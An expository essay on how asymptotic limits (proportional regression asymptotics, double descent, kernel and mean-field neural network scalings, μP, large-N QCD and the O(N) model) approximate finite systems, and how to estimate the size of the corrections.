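Huber (1973), in *Robust Regression*, let the number of parameters $p$ grow with the number of observations $N$. His series expansion in powers of $p/N$ mostly agreed with simulations down to four observations per parameter. He also proved that if the errors are not Gaussian and $p/N$ tends to a positive constant, some combination of the least-squares estimates does not become Gaussian (as stated by Bickel, 2012, in *Robustness and High Dimensional Data*). Each fitted value contains a share of its own observation's error, and these shares average $p/N$. If that average stays at one half, individual errors still noticeably affect the fitted values however much data there is, so the central limit theorem doesn't apply.

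For a long time, statisticians mostly let $p$ grow more slowly than $N$, so that $p/N$ still went to zero. A fixed ratio was already normal in random matrix theory, which grew out of results like Marchenko and Pastur's. El Karoui and co-authors brought its methods to robust regression, which replaces the squared error with a loss that is less sensitive to outliers. Huber had shown that with $p$ fixed and a known error distribution, the best loss is the one given by maximum likelihood. El Karoui (2013), in *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators*, recounts the group's finding that at a fixed ratio another loss does better, and that the best choice depends on $p/N$. In his theorem, the original error appears with an added independent Gaussian term whose size depends on the ratio, so a loss designed for the original errors alone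 is no longer the right one. The choice of sequence can therefore change which method a statistician should use, as well as the size of the error bars.

Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A common rule of thumb is that five or ten observations per parameter are enough. Sur and Candès (2018) tested this in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* on simulated data with 4,000 observations and 800 independent Gaussian inputs. They scaled the true coefficients so that the log-odds had a variance of 5, which keeps most of the probabilities away from 0 and 1.

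Classical theory predicts nearly unbiased estimates, but in the simulation the fitted coefficients were centred on 1.499 times the true ones. Ignoring the scatter around that value, an outcome with a true probability of 88% would get an estimate of 95%. For inputs with no effect on the outcome, the standard deviation of the estimates over 10,000 simulated data sets was about 4.75, where classical theory gives 2.66, so the variance was about three times the predicted value. Such an input should get a p-value below 5% in 5% of data sets, but it did so in 10.8%. It got a p-value below 0.01% about fourteen times as often as it should, which matters a great deal when screening thousands of genes.

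Sur and Candès then worked out the proportional limit. It is described by three equations in three unknowns, which depend only on $p/N$ and the overall signal strength. Solving them gives a bias factor of 1.499 and a standard deviation of 4.744. At ten observations per parameter the predicted factor is 1.1678, so coefficients are still 17% too large under the stricter rule of thumb. Simulations at that ratio gave 1.1703 with 2,000 observations, 1.1687 with 4,000 and 1.1681 with 8,000.

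The classical theorem is still true. With 800 inputs and enough additional data, the bias would vanish, but the theorem isn't a good guide to what happens with 4,000 observations.

### What justifies a sequence

One might want the sequence to describe what researchers do as their data grow. Koenker (1986), in *Asymptotic Theory and Econometric Practice*, mocked the classical picture for requiring a researcher who receives hundreds of new observations every day and re-estimates the same model each time without ever thinking of a new question. In 733 published wage equations, Koenker found that the number of parameters grew roughly as the fourth root of the sample size, so sixteen times as much data went with about twice as many parameters.

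This is good evidence against a fixed $p$, but it doesn't support a fixed ratio either, since $p/N$ still goes to zero along Koenker's sequence. I also think it's a mistake to require a sequence to predict how a study will actually grow. Lei and colleagues consider a study with 50 participants and 40 variables. Perhaps nobody will ever enlarge it, but the researcher still needs a limit that resembles the study as it stands. Lei and colleagues argue for holding $p/N$ at 0.8 because that keeps the estimation problem equally hard as it grows.

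They tested the idea by simulation with a robust loss. For each ratio of parameters to observations from 0.1 to 0.9, they compared the distribution of an estimated coefficient at $N = 50$ with two approximations to the limits, both at $N = 1{,}000$. One kept the original number of parameters and the other kept the ratio. Keeping the ratio fixed was more accurate at every ratio for Gaussian errors and for a moderately heavy-tailed distribution. For Cauchy errors, which are so heavy-tailed that they have no mean, keeping the number of parameters fixed was more accurate at small ratios but less accurate at large ones. The reason to use proportional asymptotics is therefore its accuracy at ordinary sizes, which has to be checked for each problem.

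### Double descent

The change of limit also made it possible to calculate double descent, which the classical sequence excludes. In many machine learning methods, test error rises as the number of parameters $p$ approaches the number of data points $N$, then falls as more parameters are added. The classical sequence keeps $p$ fixed while $N$ grows, so the point $p = N$ only gets further away.

Beyond that point, infinitely many choices of weights fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. For this solution, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the proportional limit of the excess error, which for noise variance 1 is

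$$|\beta|^2\left(1-\frac{1}{\gamma}\right) + \frac{1}{\gamma-1} \qquad \text{for } \gamma > 1.$$

The first term is the part of the signal that $N$ data points cannot determine in $p$ dimensions. The second term comes from the noise, and it shrinks as $\gamma$ grows because the nonzero sample eigenvalues move away from zero again.

In this simple model the lowest error still occurs with fewer parameters than data points. Belkin and colleagues gave an example where it doesn't. The answer depends weakly on 100 inputs, there are 40 data points, and the fit uses a random selection of $p$ inputs. With a signal of total strength 1 and noise variance 0.04, their formula gives these average squared errors, noise included:

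| Inputs used | 0 | 20 | 38 | 39 to 41 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 1.04 | 1.72 | 25.7 | infinite | 1.57 | 0.67 |

Using all 100 inputs is best, although they outnumber the data points. This result depends on selecting the inputs at random. If someone who knew which inputs were most useful added those first, the best number would be at most 40. Belkin and colleagues also cite Hastie and colleagues' result that a well-tuned penalty on large weights removes the peak.

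The formula behind this table is exact without taking a limit, but it requires Gaussian inputs. Hastie and colleagues derived their limit for independent inputs of almost any distribution, and extended the analysis to correlated inputs and to features computed by a random layer of neurons. Their simulations with 200 data points lie close to the limiting curves. Taking a limit here made the result less dependent on the unrealistic assumption of Gaussian inputs.

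### What the proportional limit still idealizes

The assumptions about inputs remain the weakest part of the theory. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) assumes independent Gaussian features to make the proof clear, and acknowledges that such white noise often has little practical use. Sur and Candès tried inputs with values 0, 1 and 2, like the genetic variants in medical studies, and their predictions held up. But they drew each input independently, and real genes are not independent of one another.

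Random vectors with many independent standard Gaussian entries have nearly the same length. With 800 entries, the length is about 28, and about 95% of such vectors are within 5% of that. Real data points can vary in length far more. Lei and colleagues warn that common models of random inputs all have limitations of this kind, and that researchers should check their data before relying on confidence statements based on these models.

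Fixing the right ratio may not be enough. If an experiment divides people into groups of five and estimates one average per group, $p/N$ is 1/5 however many groups there are, the same ratio as in Sur and Candès's simulation. But each estimate depends on only five people, so it never becomes Gaussian unless the errors already are. Lei and colleagues use a counterexample of this type to show that their theorem needs its conditions on the inputs.

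The proportional limit can also make a chance event certain. Logistic regression has no finite solution if some weighted sum of the inputs perfectly separates the yes cases from the no cases. In the limit, the probability of this is 0 on one side of a boundary and 1 on the other. The boundary is at $p/N = 1/2$ when the inputs have no effect and yes and no are equally likely. At a ratio of 0.4, the limiting probability is 0, but a counting formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives 18% for 20 observations and 0.2% for 200. *Finite Sample Rates for Logistic Regression with Small Noise or Few Samples* notes more generally that an analysis of finite samples has to deal with the possibility that no finite solution exists.

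The gap is larger for neural networks. Hastie and colleagues connect their linear model to networks only through lazy training, so the model leaves out feature learning. Huang and Deng add that the Marchenko–Pastur law strictly applies only to covariance matrices of independent samples. In trained networks, the matrices of second derivatives of the loss have more large eigenvalues than the law predicts.

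### When width, depth and data all grow

When more than one quantity goes to infinity, the order can matter. Take least squares with the length of $\beta$ held fixed. If $N$ goes to infinity first and $p$ afterwards, the excess error is 0. If $p$ goes to infinity first, the excess error is $|\beta|^2$, the same as from always predicting zero. If $N$ and $p$ grow together, the excess error depends on their ratio.

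Simon and colleagues say that some limits for networks commute (either order gives the same result), provided the weights scale sensibly with size. They say that others depend on a ratio, such as data to width, data to parameters, or width to depth in networks without skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past the layer).

The kernel theorem of Jacot and colleagues keeps the data set fixed as the width goes to infinity, so the numbers of images per neuron and per weight both go to zero. The two-layer network from the start has a width of 1,000 and 785,000 weights, and it is trained on 60,000 images, which gives 60 images per neuron and 0.08 per weight. Treating 0.08 as zero may be harmless, but it is hard to see why 60 should count as small.

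The choice matters especially for language models, because developers who want the best model for a given amount of computation increase the data in proportion to the parameters. Simon and colleagues point out that a model with infinitely many parameters and a fixed data set can fit its data perfectly, so it cannot reproduce how error depends on model size in practice. They think joint limits are probably necessary to study that dependence.

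An experimenter can test whether the choice matters by running the four-width comparison twice, once with a fixed data set and once with a data set that grows fourfold at each step along with the width. If the tangent kernel settles in the first series but keeps changing in the second, the theorem describes wide networks on a fixed data set, and it would be a mistake to apply it to networks that grow with their data.

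## Choosing how weights scale as a network widens

Even with the data set fixed, a network's infinite-width limit depends on whether and how the output factor, the size of the starting weights and the learning rate change with the width. The two-layer network from the start, with a width of 1,000, has an output factor of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about $32/1000$. It therefore belongs both to a sequence of networks with the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ and to one with the factor $32/n$. With suitable learning rates, both sequences have a limit, but the hidden features freeze only in the $1/\sqrt{n}$ limit.

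### How far each weight moves

Suppose that the weights, the inputs and the network's error on a training example are all about 1 in size. With the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$, the derivatives of the output are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i} = \frac{\sigma(w_i \cdot x)}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = \frac{a_i\,\sigma'(w_i \cdot x)\,x}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With a fixed learning rate, one gradient step therefore moves each weight by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The output changes by the derivative times the movement, so each neuron contributes about $1/n$. Under gradient descent, these contributions all have the same sign, so the $n$ of them add up to about 1. If the signs were random, the contributions would mostly cancel and leave about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

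At a width of 10,000, each weight moves by about 0.01 while the output moves by about 1. The tangent kernel is an average over neurons of terms that depend on their weights. Each term therefore changes by about 0.01, and the average changes by at most about that much. These changes shrink as the width grows, which is why the kernel freezes.

Dividing by $n$ instead makes each derivative about $1/n$, so with the old learning rate both the weights and the output move by only 0.0001. If the learning rate is multiplied by $n$, each weight moves by about 1, as much as its starting size, and the output again moves by about 1. The hidden features and the kernel both change.

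| Output factor | Learning rate | Each weight moves (n = 10,000) | Output moves (n = 10,000) | Wide limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | η | 0.01 | 1 | features freeze |
| 1/√n | η√n | 1 | 100 | output blows up |
| 1/n | η | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | nothing learned |
| 1/n | ηn | 1 | 1 | features change |

A higher learning rate alone can't restore feature learning under the $1/\sqrt{n}$ factor, because the output overshoots.

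The output factor also matters at a fixed width. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and co-authors, training a network of width 200 with an output factor of $\alpha/n$ to imitate a three-neuron network. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weights grew and lined up with the directions of the three neurons. With $\alpha = 30$, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

### Every layer learns in the kernel limit

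In the NTK limit, the hidden layers learn even though their features are frozen. Their weights move by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, just as the output weights do, and the combined effect of these changes on the output doesn't vanish. People sometimes conclude from the frozen features that only the last layer learns. *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren's online introduction for interpretability researchers, makes this mistake when it says that the early layers freeze and only the last one learns large-scale structure.

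The kernel shows how much each layer contributes. For a two-layer ReLU network and inputs of length 1, Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, gives the limiting kernel as

$$\frac{(\pi - \varphi)\cos\varphi}{2\pi} + \frac{(\pi - \varphi)\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi}{2\pi},$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two inputs, in radians. The first term comes from the hidden weights and the second from the output weights. For identical inputs, each is exactly 1/2. For inputs at an angle of 60 degrees, they are 0.17 and 0.30. The last layer's share is smaller in deeper networks. With ten layers of weights and identical inputs it is one tenth, by a formula in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025).

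Training only the last layer removes the first term and gives a random-feature model. This is also a kernel method, but it has a different kernel and so generally makes different predictions.

### The mean-field limit

With the factor $1/n$, the network's output is an average over its neurons. Each neuron is a point with coordinates $(a, w)$, and the network is a cloud of $n$ such points. As $n$ grows, the cloud approaches a smooth density $\rho$, and the output becomes

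$$f(x) = \int a\,\sigma(w \cdot x)\,\rho(a,w)\,da\,dw.$$

Under gradient flow with the learning rate $\eta n$, the output weights obey

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = -\eta \sum_\alpha \big(f(x_\alpha) - y_\alpha\big)\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x_\alpha),$$

and a similar equation holds for the hidden weights. The width has cancelled out. A neuron's velocity $v$ depends only on its own weights and on the network's current errors, which in turn depend on the whole cloud. The density therefore evolves like a fluid:

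$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} = -\nabla \cdot (\rho\, v).$$

Physicists call such a theory a mean-field theory, because each particle responds to the average effect of all the others. Dmitry and Lauren illustrate this with a wide two-layer network on two-dimensional inputs, whose trained neurons formed a clover-leaf pattern. They trained 2,048 new neurons separately, each responding only to the finished network. Together the new neurons formed the same pattern and reached a similar loss. When the finished network was closer to the frozen-feature limit, the new neurons did not reproduce it.

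The mean-field limit keeps feature learning but is harder to analyse because its equation is nonlinear. Favero notes that theoretical progress has been mostly limited to two-layer networks. The guarantees are also weaker. Chizat and Bach showed in 2018 that training in this limit reaches the lowest possible loss if it converges, but their result does not guarantee convergence.

### Classifying the scalings

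Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified the infinite-width limits of fully connected networks of any depth. They let each layer's multiplier, the size of its starting weights, and the overall learning rate vary as powers of the width. They excluded scalings under which the network diverges or its output never changes, and proved that under every other scaling, either the features in the last hidden layer change in the limit or the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both.

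A two-layer network shows why no limit lies between frozen features and changing ones. If the output is divided by $n^s$, with $s$ between 1/2 and 1, a learning rate of $\eta n^{2s-1}$ keeps the change in the output at about 1. Each weight then changes by about $n^{s-1}$. As the width $n$ grows, this change shrinks to zero for any $s$ below 1, so the features freeze, and they keep changing only at $s = 1$.

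But the movement can shrink very slowly. With $s = 0.9$, weights move by about 0.4 at a width of 10,000, and reaching 0.01 would take a width of $10^{20}$. The limit is a kernel method, yet every network anyone could build along this sequence would learn features. Dmitry and Lauren say it is meaningless to ask which regime a real network is in, since the regimes exist only at infinite width. That seems right if the answer must be one regime or the other, but an experimenter can still measure how far the features move.

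The theorem assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows and that the activation function is tanh or a smoothed ReLU. Yang and Hu point out that a linear network with one hidden layer is an exception if only its first layer is trained, because it then both changes its features and follows a fixed kernel. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers, for which the alternative to feature learning is a nonlinear version of the kernel regime.

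In pretraining, a network learns one task before being adapted to another. If its features never change, a new output layer trained on top of them gains nothing from the earlier training. Yang and Hu tested this with Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word, by using the vectors to complete analogies. The kernel limit's accuracy was close to zero. Their feature-learning limit was more accurate than finite networks, whose accuracy approached the limit's as they got wider.

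### Maximal update parameterization

Dividing by $n$ in every layer doesn't work for deep networks. A neuron in a middle layer adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a random starting weight. If those weights are about $1/n$ in size, the sum is only about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the signal shrinks toward zero as the network widens. The starting weights have to be about $1/\sqrt{n}$ to keep the sum near 1 in size. Training, however, changes the weights in ways correlated with the inputs, so $n$ changes of size $1/n$ are enough to change the sum by about 1.

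At a width of 10,000, a middle-layer weight might start at 0.01 and change by only 0.0001, or 1%. Together, such changes still shift the neuron's total input by about 1. Small changes in individual weights are therefore not enough to show that a deep network is in the kernel regime, and one has to look at its features as well.

Yang and Hu's maximal update parameterization (μP) applies this reasoning to every layer, so that each learns as fast as it can without blowing up. For a network with two hidden layers of width $n$, it gives these rules:

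| Weights | Starting size | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | independent of n | ηn | η |
| First to second hidden layer | 1/√n | η | η/n |
| Second hidden layer to output | 1/n | η/n | η/n |

Adam is a widely used adaptive optimizer. For a network with one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

The standard parameterization, the default in common software, starts the output weights at $1/\sqrt{n}$ and uses one learning rate for all layers. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows the problem with a linear network $f(x) = (V \cdot U)\,x$, where the $n$ entries of $U$ start at size 1 and those of $V$ at $1/\sqrt{n}$. A gradient step with learning rate 1 adds $\theta U$ to $V$ and $\theta V$ to $U$, where $\theta$ depends on the error. The new output is

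$$\big(V \cdot U + \theta\, U \cdot U + \theta\, V \cdot V + \theta^2\, U \cdot V\big)\,x.$$

Since $U \cdot U$ is about $n$, the output jumps by about $10{,}000\,\theta x$ at a width of 10,000. Dividing the learning rate by $n$ prevents the jump, but because $V \cdot V$ is only about 1, the change in $U$ contributes a ten-thousandth as much as the change in $V$. Almost all the learning therefore happens in the last layer, unlike in the NTK limit. Under μP, each layer contributes about $\theta x$.

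### Reusing a learning rate at a larger width

Developers cannot afford to train a very large model many times to find its best learning rate $\eta$, so they would like to find it on a small model and reuse it. If performance as a function of $\eta$ converges as the network widens, the best $\eta$ should converge too. *Tensor Programs V* explains this by analogy with choosing a multiplier $c$ for a sum of $n$ random numbers. If the best multiplier is $2/\sqrt{n}$, it is 0.2 for 100 numbers and 0.02 for 10,000. The constant 2 can therefore be reused for the larger sum, where a multiplier of 0.2 would be ten times too large.

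The experiments mostly support this. On a standard set of small images, the best learning rate under the standard parameterization changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192. In a translation task, the researchers tuned a model a quarter as wide as the full one and copied its settings to the full model. The full model's median score was 35.33, against 35.00 when they used the same amount of computation to tune it directly. Copying the settings under the standard parameterization made training diverge.

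They also tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with OpenAI's original settings. The rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention and lower numerical precision, which weakens the comparison. The divergence in the translation task is better evidence that the scaling itself matters.

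The method doesn't transfer settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay, because they depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Transfer across depth has only experimental support, and the best size of the starting weights did not transfer well. In experiments, the small model also generally needed a width of at least about 256.

The theory does not fully explain why the method is useful. A limit theorem implies that both the best learning rate and the loss converge as the network widens. If both converged at the same width, the small model would already be as good as the large one. The method is useful only because the best learning rate converges at a much smaller width than the loss does, and *Tensor Programs V* leaves the reason as an open question.

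Simon and colleagues concede that the theory is asymptotic, while people train models whose widths are far smaller than their data sets. They cite later work suggesting that, under μP, a few statistics of the network converge quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings. That would be the right kind of explanation, since it concerns the speed of convergence at ordinary widths. For now, the limit behind μP has guided design well but does not fully explain why that guidance works.

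### Exceptions to the two-way division

St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that the division between kernel and feature-learning limits is too simple. They accept that individual neurons barely change in the kernel regime, but say that a whole layer can still change substantially. They prove that the inner product of two inputs' hidden representations varies during training, even as the width goes to infinity.

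This is compatible with Yang and Hu's theorem, because the two papers use different measures of change. If each of $n$ neurons changes by $1/\sqrt{n}$, the layer's total change has length $\sqrt{n \times 1/n} = 1$ at every width. But the representation has a length of about $\sqrt{n}$, or 100 at a width of 10,000, so the relative change is 1% at that width and shrinks as the network widens. Yang and Hu divide the inner product by $n$, which makes changes of this size vanish in the limit. St-Arnaud and colleagues also say that they keep the last hidden layer finite while the others widen. The last hidden layer would be expected to keep changing in that sequence of networks, which differs from Yang and Hu's.

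Their experiment is hard to interpret. In a ReLU network trained on text, the length of the last hidden layer's change was 4.9 at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at 30,000. The typical change per neuron therefore rose from 0.049 to 0.061, whereas in the kernel regime it should have fallen to about 0.028. These networks may not have been in the kernel regime at all, but two widths are too few to tell.

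They also object that Yang and Hu's Word2Vec test used a linear network with one hidden layer, where different words start with unrelated features. With two hidden layers and ReLUs, the starting features are correlated. But each word has its own input coordinate, so the correlation is the same for every pair of different words (about 0.32 in the second hidden layer) and doesn't help to tell which words are alike.

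A clearer exception comes from treating neurons unequally. Caron, Ayed and colleagues (2025), in *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling*, studied two-layer networks in which neuron $j$ has the output factor $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$, with

$$\lambda_j = \frac{\gamma}{n} + (1-\gamma)\,p_j.$$

The shares $p_j$ are unequal and add up to 1 (for finite $n$, after rescaling). With $\gamma = 1$, the scaling is the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ factor. With $\gamma$ below 1, some neurons keep a fixed share of the output at any width, so their weights keep moving. Caron and colleagues trained only the hidden weights and proved that, for large enough networks, features change exactly when $\gamma < 1$. When $\gamma > 0$, the training error also goes to zero with high probability, because the equally scaled part of the kernel stays nearly constant and keeps the error falling. So for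 $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, a network can learn features and still have the kind of convergence guarantee usually associated with the kernel limit. Yang and Hu's classification doesn't cover this case because it includes only networks where all neurons in a layer are scaled alike.

More regimes may appear when the task grows along with the model. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, studied a simpler model that learns to write a large array of numbers as a sum of products. They let both the array and the model grow, and found a kernel regime, two mean-field regimes, and one in which the starting weights are so large that training mostly shrinks them. They regard a complete classification for neural networks as an open problem.

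Depth raises the same difficulty. Simon and colleagues report that, in networks with skip connections, dividing each layer's contribution by the depth gives a different limit from dividing it by the square root of the depth. Language models trained under the two rules converge to qualitatively different solutions, and it is not yet clear which limit theorists should study.

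## Estimating how far a finite system is from its limit

Knowing how a network's weights scale with its width is enough to identify the limit it approaches, but not to tell how close it is at a width of 1,000. One way to estimate this is to restore some of what the limit leaves out and see how much the prediction changes. Philosophers of science call this de-idealization.

Ernan McMullin, who is usually credited with the idea, argued in 1985 that scientists justify a simplified model by gradually adding complications back. One of his examples was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which an electron orbits a motionless nucleus according to Newton's laws. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity, which changed the atom's energies by only about one part in 100,000 but accounted for fine splittings in hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's model did not explain. Physicists could then tell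 when it was safe to ignore relativity.

Critics reply that nobody can add back everything a model leaves out. Bohr and Sommerfeld treated the proton as a point, and physicists had no theory of its interior until decades later. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan add that scientists don't usually start from a full description of the world and simplify it, so they have no steps to reverse. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, accept these points but think they defeat only an unrealistic version of McMullin's proposal. In their view, agreement with measurements, or with another model that is only somewhat more realistic, can justify some trust in a model. They describe three procedures.

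The most exact one varies a parameter within a single family of models. The ideal gas law $PV = RT$, for one mole of gas, belongs to the family

$$\left(P + \frac{a}{V^2}\right)(V - b) = RT,$$

where $a$ measures the attraction between molecules and $b$ the space they take up. Setting both to zero gives back the ideal gas. For nitrogen at freezing point and normal pressure, each correction is below 0.3%. If we squeeze the gas into a hundredth of the volume, the molecules' size raises the pressure by 21% and their attraction lowers it by 27%. The ideal gas law is then off by only 6%, but that is partly luck.

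Convergence alone doesn't tell us whether a particular gas is thin enough for the idealized model to be close to the realistic one. Luo and Chua therefore go too far when they say that this kind of convergence makes the two models close by any standard.

When there is no suitable parameter to vary, physicists can check whether a feature also appears in a model built on different assumptions. The earliest solutions for black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that the singularities inside them were artefacts of that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities form under much more general conditions. Such a check can show that a feature is robust, but it doesn't necessarily measure the error.

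The remaining procedure compares successive refinements of a model with measurements. The point of the Moon's orbit closest to the Earth advances by about 3.04 degrees a month. Early calculations from Newton's law of gravity gave only half of that, and some astronomers began to doubt the law. Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation to second order and recovered most of the missing motion. In modern notation, the advance is a series in $m$, the length of the month divided by that of the year:

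$$360^\circ \times \left(\tfrac{3}{4}m^2 + \tfrac{225}{32}m^3 + \tfrac{4071}{128}m^4 + \dots\right) = 1.51^\circ + 1.06^\circ + 0.36^\circ + \dots$$

Stopping after the first term is not safe, even though $m$ is only 0.075, because the next coefficient is more than nine times as large and nearly makes up for the extra factor of $m$.

### A theory with three colours

Physicists have a lot of experience with this problem from quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong nuclear force. In QCD, quarks carry one of three kinds of charge, called colours, and gluons transmit the force between them. Calculations usually expand in powers of the force's strength $g$, but this fails for the force that holds a proton together, because $g$ is not small there. In 1974 Gerard 't Hooft replaced the three colours by $N$ colours and expanded in $1/N$ instead, around the limit $N \to \infty$ with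 $\lambda = g^2N$ held fixed.

Feynman diagrams show why he fixed this combination. They are drawings of the ways that particles can interact, and each one stands for a term in the calculation. Every gluon that passes between two quarks contributes a factor of $g^2$, and every closed loop of colour contributes a factor of $N$, because any of the $N$ colours can go round it. *Background field and time dependence effects in holographic models* (2014) gives these factors for a quark and an antiquark. With no gluon between them the diagram is proportional to $N$, with one gluon to $g^2N^2 = \lambda N$, and with two gluons, one after the other, to $g^4N^3 = \lambda^2N$. If $\lambda$ is fixed, all three grow in proportion to $N$.

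If the two gluons cross, the diagram can't be drawn on a flat sheet without lines passing over each other. It has one colour loop instead of three, so it is proportional to $g^4N = \lambda^2/N$, which is smaller by a factor of $N^2$. Only diagrams that can be drawn without such crossings, called planar, remain in the limit. The rest give corrections in powers of $1/N$.

The real world has $N = 3$ colours, so the crossed diagram is only nine times smaller. Even the planar theory has no exact solution, as *The Large $N_c$ limit of QCD on the lattice* (2020) notes, so physicists measure the distance to the limit by simulation. They replace space and time with a grid of points, called a lattice, and simulate the theory with different numbers of colours.

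The results for gluons alone are very good. Gluons can bind together into particles called glueballs. *Features of SU(N) Gauge Theories* reports simulations with two to five colours, in which the mass of the lightest glueball, in units set by the force between distant quarks, was well described by

$$3.341 + \frac{1.75}{N^2}.$$

At $N = 3$ the correction is 0.19, or 6% of the limit. Two heavier glueballs were also within about 6% of their limits, and the formulas generally worked even for two colours, which was a surprise. Athenodorou and Teper (2021), in *SU(N) gauge theories in 3+1 dimensions*, extended such simulations to twelve colours and finer grids. They also discuss Sp(2N) theories, which have the same planar limit but approach it more slowly, with corrections of order $1/N$ instead of $1/N^2$.

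Adding quarks makes the corrections larger. A diagram with a quark loop is smaller than the leading ones by a factor of $N_f/N$, where $N_f$ is the number of quark types. With two types and three colours, that factor is 2/3. *Non-perturbative determination of meson masses and low-energy constants in large-N QCD* (Bonanno, García Pérez and colleagues, 2025) compares results from several simulations. The table gives two of the quantities in a common unit. The quark condensate measures how densely quark-antiquark pairs fill empty space, and the pion slope measures how fast the pion's squared mass grows with the quark mass.

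| Colours | Types of quark | Condensate per colour | Pion slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.113 | – |
| 3 | 2 | 0.053 | 5.37 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.069 | 5.60 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.077 | 5.15 |
| infinite | any fixed number | 0.135 | 6.41 |

At $N = 3$ colours and without quark loops, the condensate is about a sixth below the limit, but with two types of quark it is 61% below.

The pion slope is more treacherous. It barely changes between three and five colours, and anyone who had only those values would conclude that it had already converged to about 5. Bonanno and colleagues could calculate the limit separately, because with infinitely many colours a grid with a single point behaves like a large one. That let them use up to 841 colours. Their fit for two types of quark is

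$$6.37 - \frac{9.2}{N} + \frac{19.8}{N^2}.$$

At three colours the corrections are −3.1 and +2.2, and at five they are −1.8 and +0.8. In both cases they partly cancel, leaving the slope about 1 below its limit. The coefficients are uncertain (the last one by about half its size), but the gap between 5.15 and 6.41 doesn't depend on the fit.

The same thing could happen with networks. If test error is the same at widths of 128, 256 and 512, it may have converged, or two corrections may be cancelling. Theorists can often compute the infinite-width value from the limiting kernel, so experimenters don't have to guess it from the trend.

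Some predictions made in the limit of infinitely many colours fail badly. *Meson interactions at large $N_c$ from Lattice QCD* (2019) describes the limit as a powerful approximation with exceptions, and discusses kaon decay. A kaon can decay into two pions through two channels, each with an amplitude whose square determines the decay rate. In the limit, one amplitude is about 1.4 times the other, but the measured ratio is about 22.

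### A magnet with three components

The O(N) model also has an adjustable $N$ that equals 3 in a real case. It consists of a grid of fixed-length arrows, each with $N$ components, and neighbouring arrows tend to line up. The Ising model is the case $N = 1$. When $N = 3$, the arrows can point in any direction in space, as atoms' magnetic moments can in some real magnets. The model has an exact solution in the limit $N \to \infty$, unlike QCD in its planar limit.

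The critical exponents $\nu$, $\gamma$ and $\eta$ describe how the system behaves at and near the critical temperature $T_c$. Near $T_c$, the distance over which arrows are correlated grows as $|T - T_c|^{-\nu}$, and the response to a weak magnetic field grows as $|T - T_c|^{-\gamma}$. At $T_c$, correlations fade with distance $r$ as $1/r^{1+\eta}$ in three dimensions. The table compares the expansion's estimates for a three-dimensional grid with precise numerical values.

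| Exponent | Limit | With first correction | Value at N = 3 | Precise value at N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν | 1 | 1 − 1.08/N | 0.64 | 0.712 |
| γ | 2 | 2 − 2.43/N | 1.19 | 1.396 |
| η | 0 | 0.27/N | 0.090 | 0.038 |

The limit overestimates $\nu$ and $\gamma$ by about 40%. The first correction lowers them too far, leaving them 10% and 15% too low, and makes $\eta$ more than twice its true value. For the Ising model, the correction gives $\nu = -0.08$, while the true value is 0.63. A negative $\nu$ would mean that correlations get shorter as the magnet approaches its critical temperature.

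The answer also depends on which quantity one expands. To first order, $1/\nu = 1 + 1.08/N$, which gives $\nu = 0.735$ at $N = 3$, much closer to the true value than 0.64. The two estimates differ only in terms of order $1/N^2$ or higher, so their disagreement is a sign that those terms matter, even before one calculates them. The next term in $1/\nu$ confirms this. At $N = 3$ the first correction is 0.36 and the second is 0.34, and including both gives $\nu = 0.59$, which is less accurate than including only the first.

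With $N = 3$ colours, the lightest glueball is close to its infinite-$N$ limit, but a magnet with three components is still far from its limit. $N$ would have to be about 100 for the magnet's $\nu$ to be within 1% of its limiting value. A small $1/N$ doesn't guarantee a small correction, because the correction also depends on its coefficient and on the power of $1/N$.

### Expanding in one over the width

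For networks, theorists expand in powers of one over the width $n$. The two-layer network from the start gives a simple example before any training. Suppose that it uses ReLUs, that its starting weights are standard Gaussian variables, and that the input has length 1. Across random starts, the average fourth power of the output, divided by the square of the average squared output, is exactly

$$3 + \frac{15}{n}.$$

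The ratio is 3 for a Gaussian variable, 3.015 for a network of width 1,000, and 4.5 for a network of width 10. The network becomes Gaussian in the limit, but because the coefficient of 1/width is 15, a width of 10 is too small for the Gaussian approximation to hold even roughly.

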